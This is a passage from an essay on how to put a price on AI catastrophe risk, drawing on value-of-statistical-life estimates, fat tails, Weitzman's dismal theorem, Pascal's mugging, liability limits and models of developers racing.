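Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't follow the argument that far. Someone who believes it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. A government acting on that belief might cut pensions and medical care to build permanently isolated underground colonies, which voters wouldn't accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments should pay for precautions that mainly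 help future generations, such as refuges, only as far as people now alive are willing to.

That is a sensible basis for public policy, but it doesn't settle what future people are worth. A philosopher could accept every figure in the calculation and still think it leaves out most of what is at stake.

### Does the VSL hold for large risks?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks, and multiplying it by a large risk soon gives sums that people could not pay. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 50% risk of death would be worth $5 million, more than twice what the average American will consume in the rest of their life.

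People who pay more for safety have less left for everything else, so each further dollar is harder to give up. The table below assumes that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that the curvature of utility is 2, and that people can spread their payments evenly over the rest of their lives.

| Risk of death eliminated | VSL × risk, as a share of remaining lifetime consumption | Most a person would pay |
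|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

For the 1% risk in Jones's argument, multiplying the VSL by the risk only slightly overstates what people would pay to eliminate it. The method would be a poor guide if the risk were 10% or more, but people would still pay over a third of their consumption to eliminate a risk that large. Jones's formal model already accounts for limited income.

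Lashkari and Chevalier also both question whether extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier suggests that the public may regard it as less bad than that, and notes that some philosophers question whether extinction is bad at all. There are also reasons to think it is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that having children partly makes up for the risk of one's own death, because something of the parent survives, but extinction removes that consolation.

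But the same paper concludes that people who face extinction become more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less reason to invest in avoiding it. If other dangers gave humanity a 5% chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving the next 20 years. A precaution against an AI disaster at the end of that period would then be worth about a third as much as in an otherwise safe world.

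### Cheaper lives elsewhere

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper, objects that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, roughly 1/2,000 of the American VSL. Money spent on AI safety at close to $10 million per death averted could do far more good at those charities.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) tests whether Americans would be better off paying for their own protection, and they could be even if the same money would save more people abroad. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should use a cutoff of about $5,000 per life saved. Shulman and Thornley's precautions would avert at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each, which is 16 times that cutoff. Under their best guess about effectiveness, the cost falls to $16,000 per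 death averted, which is still above the cutoff.

The commenter doesn't conclude that AI safety is a bad investment, partly because the best charities might not be able to absorb such large sums, and partly because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The first reason doesn't apply to a small donor, since the charities can absorb a few thousand dollars.

### Guessing what the money would achieve

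The most serious weakness in all these calculations is that nobody knows how much each dollar spent on safety reduces the risk. Jones simulates a wide range of values, but the range is itself a guess. Shulman and Thornley's 1 in 1,000 figure is a judgement about what seems plausible. Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem by asking only what complete safety would be worth.

More spending could even increase the risk, a possibility that Jones's model rules out by assumption. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observes that people in AI safety often accuse one another of making matters worse, and would worry that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. A government could reduce that danger by increasing spending gradually and checking the results, though it can't easily check whether it has prevented an extinction.

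Lashkari asks whether people might dislike not knowing the probabilities, in addition to disliking the risk itself. A very cautious planner would judge each policy by its worst plausible outcome. This could mean spending less rather than more, because if the worst plausible case is that safety research achieves nothing, the planner would spend nothing on it.

He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the pace too. Jones's 2025 model assumes that income grows at the same rate whatever people spend on safety, so it leaves out the losses from any delay, including deaths from diseases that AI would have cured sooner.

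### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Asteroids also threaten whole countries or all of humanity, and governments have had time to decide what to do about them. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, at least 90% of the large asteroids and comets that come near the Earth, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of an asteroid that was no threat to the Earth but was large enough to destroy a city.

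Chevalier estimates that without these efforts, the chance of an asteroid devastating the United States would be 2.4 in a million each year, and guesses that the programme halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which averts about 4,080 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. If the programme cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, each death averted cost about $0.75 million. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now.

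The gap is probably smaller than that. About two-fifths of Chevalier's yearly risk comes from asteroids that could destroy a single city, but Chevalier counts a strike by one of them anywhere in the United States as killing every American. Counting only the larger asteroids raises the price to about $1.2 million per death. But Chevalier also leaves out lives outside the United States and any benefits after the first ten years, though the reduction in risk may be permanent. Including either would lower the price again.

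Even if the $0.75 million figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the US government values a life at so little. NASA bought this protection, so the figure is only a lower limit on what the government would pay to protect a life. An upper limit would have to come from an asteroid defence that the government refused to fund. Chevalier instead assumes that every further dollar would protect as many people as the dollars already spent. In that case, the decision not to spend more does imply a low price. The ten years in which NASA had little money for the search are better evidence of underspending, but Chevalier doesn't estimate what a faster search would have achieved.

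If the government did pass up cheap protection, it may not have been because the public didn't care. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that people find very small probabilities hard to judge, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Countries can also leave the work to others. NASA and the European Space Agency appear to account for the vast majority of the world's spending on asteroid defence, and Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States.

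Chevalier expects both problems to be worse for AI, because experts disagree far more about the probability of disaster and countries that ignore the risk stand to make money. But governments sometimes spend heavily on a distant threat. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP. That is at least 500 times the roughly $300 million the US spent on asteroid defence in 2025.

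## What happens when extreme losses or tiny probabilities dominate the estimate?

Suppose one AI system causes ten deaths every year, and another has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of causing ten million deaths but otherwise harms nobody. Each carries ten expected deaths a year, so a developer with a cutoff of $10 million per expected death averted would pay up to $100 million a year to make either one safe. Over a century, the first system kills 1,000 people, while the second has a 99.99% chance of killing nobody.

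A single cutoff treats the two systems alike. Some people think the unlikely disaster should be priced higher, and others doubt that anyone can estimate its probability well enough to price it.

### Extra weight for large disasters

Part of the case for paying more to prevent the large disaster is that a simple death count omits the deaths that follow indirectly. After a small accident, hospitals can treat the victims and governments keep working. Ten million deaths at once could overwhelm both, and more people would then die of hunger or untreated illness. But the developer can add those deaths to its estimate of harm and apply the same cutoff as before.

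Catastrophe aversion goes further and gives each death more weight when it is part of a larger disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) argues that a small chance of killing many people is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. Kent reasons that rational people are normally averse to risk, and that society loses at least N times as much from N deaths as from one.

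"At least" doesn't specify how much worse the gamble is. One simple way to specify this is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power above 1. With a power of 1.1, ten million deaths count as 50 million, and the developer should pay up to $500 million a year to eliminate the remote disaster. With a power of 2, it should pay up to ten million times the original $100 million. No evidence establishes the right power, so a developer could use this method to justify almost any figure.

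Giving disasters extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the developer has $100 million and can either end the steady toll, which averts ten expected deaths a year, or halve the chance of the disaster, which averts five. If it gives the disaster five times the weight, it will choose the second option and accept five more expected deaths a year. Those victims lose as much as anyone who dies in a catastrophe. Some people would even give a shared disaster less weight. A couple might prefer to fly on the same plane so that neither would have to live without the other if it crashed.

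Regulators can build catastrophe aversion into a risk ceiling. Under a proportional limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the permitted expected deaths stay the same. A steeper limit might require it to be a hundred times rarer. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites have used the steeper form, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least ten people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100. Extended to ten million deaths, the same rule would permit a yearly chance of 1 in 10¹⁷.

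Even a limit that tightens only in proportion to the number of deaths becomes extremely strict for the largest disasters. Kent starts from British radiation guidance that, in effect, forbids a greater than 1 in a million yearly risk of killing about five people. The equivalent limit for killing everyone on Earth is about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. No AI developer could show that its models meet such a limit.

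### Fat tails

Suppose that accidents become five times less likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. Larger accidents then contribute more to expected harm, because deaths grow faster than the probability shrinks. The table compares this case with one in which the probability halves with every ten additional deaths.

| Deaths in the accident | Fat tail: chance per year | Fat tail: expected deaths | Thin tail: chance per year | Thin tail: expected deaths |
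|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 1 in 5,120 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 4 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 8 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 1 in 6,250 | 16 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 in 31,250 | 32 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 million | 1 in 156,250 | 64 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
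| Total | | 127 | | 1.02 |

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. In the fat-tailed case here, the rarest accident accounts for half of all expected deaths.

Past accidents are a poor guide to such a risk. A century of records would typically include about ten accidents with 10 deaths and two with 100, and there is a 61% chance that it would include no deadlier accident. An analyst who averaged those records would estimate about three deaths a year, but the true figure is 127.

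A developer that measured success by the number of incidents could also badly overestimate its safeguards. A filter that prevented every accident with up to 10,000 deaths would stop 99.8% of all accidents but reduce expected deaths by only 12%.

The total also depends on the largest accident the analyst includes. Another row, for accidents that kill 100 million people, would add 128 expected deaths and double the total. At a $10 million VSL, the value of a measure that removes 1% of the whole risk would then rise from $12.7 million to $25.5 million.

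Nordhaus (2010) suggests a test for this problem in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and decide to ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis including earthquakes ten times rarer, a hundred times rarer and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, they can safely ignore the remaining tail. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the analysis has no stable answer.

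### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman showed that an economic analysis of climate change could fail this test completely. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, as a multiple of consumption today. The amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

β × E[C^−η]

where β discounts the future, η is the curvature of utility, and E means the average over all possible futures. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, so C^−η becomes enormous in futures where consumption nearly collapses.

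If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve and economists knew its spread, the average value of an extra unit of consumption would be finite. As collapses in consumption got more severe, their probability would shrink faster than the value of an extra unit grew. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread might be larger than they estimate. Allowing for that possibility fattens the tail, so the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the average is infinite for any finite number of observations.

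For example, suppose the curvature is 2 and a collapse to 1% of today's consumption has a chance of about 1 in 450. An extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much in that future as it is today, so the collapse adds about 22 to the unit's average value. A collapse to 0.01% with a chance of 1 in 7,200 is 16 times less likely but adds about 14,000.

Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, which depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the value of a statistical life is 100 times yearly consumption and the curvature is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. But the catastrophe here is the end of civilisation, and preventing it may be worth much more per person than saving an individual life. At 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor drops to 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst future becomes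 100 times as valuable. Under the dismal theorem, the price of future consumption grows without limit as the value of preventing catastrophe does. The price is finite for any given value, but depends heavily on a number nobody knows. Growiec and Prettner's estimates of tolerable AI risk had a similar weakness, because they depended on how little consumption makes life barely worth living.

Nordhaus objects to both of the theorem's central assumptions, one of which is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He points out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, even 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive.

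The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the chance of very low consumption, C, falls in proportion to C^k, and expected utility is finite as long as 2 + k is greater than the curvature of utility. A fat tail therefore isn't enough by itself, since expected utility is finite with k = 1.5 and a curvature of 2.5, but not with k = 1 and a curvature of 3.5. Nordhaus also finds that past collapses in consumption don't seem to have a fat enough tail, although the historical record can't include a collapse that nobody survived.

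Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem doesn't include policies, is more useful for pricing a safety measure. If no available measure can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect the choice between measures, however bad they are. A developer needs to know how much a filter changes the chance of a catastrophe, not just how large the catastrophe would be.

Weitzman later conceded much of what was in dispute. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he calls the infinite result "absurd", because no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one unit of carbon dioxide, and describes the theorem as a "cautionary tale". In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus also accepts that tail events need careful attention, but finds no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

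A developer that counts only the deaths of people now alive faces a finite worst-case loss. At $10 million per death, the loss of all 8.2 billion people comes to $82 quadrillion. But most of the expected harm may still come from outcomes nobody has observed.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even a correct price for each catastrophe can mislead a society that faces several. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with a curvature of 2 and two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless society pays to avert it. With only one disaster, people would give up 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. With two, they would give up 40% to avert either one, because a further loss hurts more when people are already going to be poorer. But they would give up only 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate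 amounts.

Suppose averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, since the 40% benefit exceeds the 35% cost. But once society has averted one disaster, averting the other is worth only 33% of what people have left. That is less than the cost, so society should avert one disaster and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

For a larger set of recurring catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert each project's cost and benefit into units of utility. The benefits then add while the costs multiply, so society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

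(1 + sum of benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

In one of their examples, preventing a large catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The large one | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| The large one and one smaller one | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 = 1.37 |
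| The two smaller ones | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 = 1.41 |

A government facing one large catastrophe and two smaller ones should avert the large one if it can avert only one. But if it starts with the large one and then considers the others one at a time, it will add one of the smaller ones and stop. It would do better to avert both smaller ones and not the large one.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real threats, using numbers they stress are rough. Averting any one of the seven would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. But with a curvature of 2, society should avert only major epidemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a curvature of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

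These results matter only when the projects are large relative to the economy, or when many small ones add up. They also disappear if the curvature is 1. The $0.8 billion a year estimated earlier for Anthropic's safety compute is about 0.003% of American GDP, so a developer can price its filters one at a time. A government that wanted to spend several per cent of GDP on AI safety, as many of Jones's simulations recommend, would have to consider its plans for pandemics and climate change at the same time.

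In this model, other dangers raise the value of averting a catastrophe because they leave survivors poorer. A danger that could kill everyone lowers that value, as in the earlier example of a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

### Destroying the world by experiment

Physicists had to decide how small a risk of destroying the world was acceptable before they tested the first atomic bomb, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit allowed almost 7,000 expected deaths. According to Kent, the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up, because the calculations had shown no plausible way for the atmosphere to ignite.

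A similar question arose around 2000 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes atomic nuclei together. One fear was that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. One group argued that if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, astronomers would see more stars explode. It concluded that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

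Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. Kent thinks officials would clearly have refused permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Regulators use the same calculation for cancer and car accidents, though the leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, dismissed the multiplication in this case as "absurd". At a $10 million VSL, 120 deaths come to $1.2 billion.

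The 120 is an upper bound on expected deaths, and the true figure may well be zero. Kent therefore asks whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk equaled the bound. If they wouldn't, the bound alone isn't reassuring, though the theoretical arguments might be. It would be a mistake to pay $1.2 billion to eliminate a risk that probably doesn't exist, but much cheaper research that lowered the bound could be well worth the money.

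AI developers have the same difficulty with test results. A developer that runs 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The true rate might be a million times lower, but a developer that prices the risk using this bound would be assuming one failure in every 1,000 uses.

Kent accepts that a collider might lead to discoveries that save many lives, and that a cost-benefit analysis should count this benefit. It could justify taking the risk, but wouldn't make the risk negligible.

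### When the argument may be wrong

A very low probability can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety study gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a study puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Someone who thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the study's argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, should put the overall risk at just over 1 in a million. With 8.2 billion people at risk, expected deaths rise from about 8 to about 8,200. At a $10 million VSL, eliminating the risk is worth about $82 billion instead of $82 million.

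A 1-in-1,000 chance that the study is flawed is a fairly generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In hospitals, where staff know that an error could kill, about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. Expert physicists have also used incorrect models when the stakes were high. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8 because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

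The case for RHIC's safety had a flaw too. It relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. But if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone studying the question would have to be on a planet that had survived by luck. RHIC started running before anyone knew whether this flaw mattered. Five years later, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for it and still estimated the risk at below 1 in a trillion a year.

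The feared disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

If a risk estimate of 10% is wrong, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. Ord and colleagues also deny that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

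A second, independent argument for safety greatly reduces the chance that the whole case fails. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider physicists argued that black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that if they didn't, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Independent arguments may be harder to find for AI safety, since Dung and Mai found that many safety techniques seem to share weaknesses.

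The formula is more useful for casting doubt on a low estimate than for replacing it. In the example, almost all of the 1-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying two guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. A developer also can't assume that its safeguards work against risks the study missed. A filter that halves the 1-in-a-billion risk averts about 4 expected deaths, and it would avert 4,100 only if it also halved the risk from whatever the study missed.

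### Three ways to treat tiny probabilities

Suppose someone proposes a $10 million project with a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ future lives. On average, it would save ten billion lives at a tenth of a cent each. A developer that ranked measures by cost per expected death averted would fund this project ahead of any filter, and anyone could outrank it by making up a larger number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

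Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends the simplest solution, treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But small risks add up. If a developer ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000, it can release 1,000 models with a 1-in-200,000 chance of catastrophe each and ignore a combined risk of about 0.5%. It can also ignore almost any risk by dividing it into scenarios that each fall below the threshold. And a safeguard that cuts a risk from just above the threshold to just below it gets credit for eliminating the risk, while further reductions get none.

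Another response is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing can be worse than 100 million deaths, a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of even the largest disaster counts as only a trillionth of a death. But the cap also makes the death of everyone on Earth no worse than the death of 100 million people. This is the reverse of catastrophe aversion, so a developer can't consistently use both at the same scale. A higher cap reduces this problem but increases the expected loss the mugger can claim from a tiny probability.

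The remaining option is to accept the estimate even when tiny chances of vast outcomes dominate it, a position known as fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting this position has even stranger consequences. For example, someone who rejects it may have to base their choices on distant events they can't affect. If the value of all human history has an upper limit, the importance of saving a life today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. But under fanaticism, ordinary safety work would lose its funding to whichever project promised the largest benefit, however unlikely.

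Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to find a comfortable position in between. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of living any longer. Refusing at some point means saying that no reward, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability. The only other way out is to accept that every exchange is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which gives up the ordinary assumption that a series of improvements leads to something better.

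The choice may matter less for AI than these examples suggest. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Someone who ignores every risk below 1 in a million can still take a 1% or 10% risk seriously.

A single safeguard may reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly. A developer that wants to ignore tiny probabilities should therefore apply its threshold to the whole risk rather than to the reduction from each safeguard. Suppose 100 safeguards each lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Together they lower it by one percentage point, but a developer that dismissed any change smaller than 1 in 1,000 would reject all of them.

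### Harms nobody has listed

An estimate of expected harm includes only the harms that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on history counts only the first kind. With a new drug, doctors know what liver damage looks like and can concentrate on how often it occurs, but *Dark Speculation* argues that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI.

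Carpenter and colleagues propose adding scenarios to the list through "dark speculation". One group writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. An agency publishes the scenario with an updated estimate of the overall risk, and the process repeats. Keeping the groups independent should make it harder for the writers to influence the underwriters' estimates.

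The American government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb in central Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over part of the city, causing property damage, interrupting business and injuring workers. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to choose a cheap nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in.

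Such detail gives underwriters something definite to price, and it can also show that a frightening story is implausible. But every added detail makes a scenario less likely, while making it more vivid and perhaps more convincing. An attack on exactly those 20 subway cars will almost certainly never happen, so an estimate useful for pricing has to cover the many similar attacks that the story represents. Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes to check that estimate against. Their model also assumes that each type of catastrophe has a finite average loss, so it doesn't handle a tail so fat that the average never converges.

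Longer lists would still change which safeguards look worthwhile. Suppose a system for quickly shutting down a model costs $20 million and averts one expected death from the harms on a developer's list. It fails a cutoff of $10 million per death. If it also averts three expected deaths from harms that nobody has listed, its true cost is $5 million per death, which meets the cutoff. The calculation counts the full benefit of a filter against one known weapon, because the developer knows which harm the filter is meant to prevent. It therefore favours specialised safeguards over general ones, and the bias is largest when the list is most incomplete.

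## Why might a developer's price on harm be lower than society's?

A developer that causes a disaster can lose only what it has, while most of the damage falls on other people. Economists call this an external cost. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a 1-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million for each of 8.2 billion lives, the expected loss to the world is $82 billion, so the gamble is bad for the world unless customers gain at least $32 billion from it. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 million.

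### What a company can lose

Even if courts made developers pay for all the damage they caused, no company could pay more than it was worth. If a disaster has probability p and would cause D dollars of damage, and the company is worth W dollars, then:

expected loss to society = p × D

expected loss to the company = p × (D or W, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, somewhat more than Covid cost the United States. Society's expected loss is $2 billion, but the company's is at most $100 million. Society should buy a safeguard that eliminates the risk for $500 million, but the company would lose money on it.

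If the $20 trillion represents 2 million deaths at $10 million each, the company's cutoff is $500,000 per expected death averted. For a disaster that kills everyone, the cutoff is about $120. It falls as the disaster gets larger, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, because it would go bankrupt either way. A safeguard that would save 1 million of the 2 million victims is worth $1 billion to society but nothing to the company.

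The company probably stands to lose less than $100 million. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under American negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. If victims had a one-in-five chance of winning, the company's expected loss from lawsuits would be $20 million. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes people who use dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. That would bring the expected loss back up to $100 million but couldn't raise it any further.

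Nobody could sue a developer after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster might still stop the courts from working. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation wouldn't be feasible. Developers also can't be held liable for some indirect contributions to risk. If a developer publishes details of its system that help others catch up, the leading companies might respond by rushing out careless products. Weil thinks people harmed by one of those products couldn't plausibly sue the developer that published the details.

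### Racing

Competition can lower the price further when safety costs speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers racing toward AI that surpasses the best human experts. Each chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least

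n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π

In the formula, n is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by n because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals' profits. The rest of the formula represents the business each developer hopes to take from its rivals. If all three developers agreed on a common pace, one of them would still win the market, and they would accept the delay for a reduction of only r.

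With Gan's numbers, a racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points, while the three developers acting together would accept it for 0.25 points. To lower the hazard by one point, the group would accept a four-month delay and the racing developer less than four days. The race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% at the common pace. The chance is 53% if only two developers race and 81% if four do.

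Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ to make the developers race at the speed he had assumed, so the model isn't evidence that real companies undervalue safety by a factor of 33. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Even the common pace is based only on the developers' own profits, and a society that also valued lives would presumably pay more for safety.

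The race also offsets some of the benefit of better safety research. In one of Gan's calculations, more productive research would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the developers kept the same speed. They go faster instead, and the risk falls only to 66%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival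 responds.

But "high" here means high enough to matter to shareholders. With a constant hazard, keeping to the safe pace is at least as profitable as racing forever only if

yearly hazard ≥ (1 − g) × growth

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and growth is how fast profits rise when both firms race. If g is one half and racing raises profits by 20% a year, the hazard has to reach 10% a year. Two firms that trusted each other completely would still make more money on average by racing at a hazard of 9%.

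*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a company that believes a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the company waits. The company faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so only the prize for deploying first affects its decision. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change that decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies deploy despite a negative expected result.

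The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if waiting has no effect on the risk. If deploying raises the chance of catastrophe even slightly, the company has to weigh the added risk times the damage against the prize, so the size matters again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause can reduce the danger because the rival may hold back too, while Tan assumes a race already under way in which the rival keeps going. Which model fits better depends on how real companies respond to each other.

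*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how competition affects safety choices. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests restraint might at least avoid provoking a rival, though people playing a simple game have much less at stake than a company does.

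### Counting only the added risk

Companies' safety policies contain a milder form of Tan's reasoning, in which a developer may say it should count only the risk it adds to what its rivals would cause anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six, including Anthropic, of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea in some form.

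Measure B from the earlier examples is a $10 million filter that averts 5 expected deaths. If nine in ten of the attackers it blocks would use a rival's model instead, it averts only half an expected death, at $20 million per death averted. That is a correct calculation of what one filter achieves, and by it a developer with a $10 million cutoff should refuse the filter.

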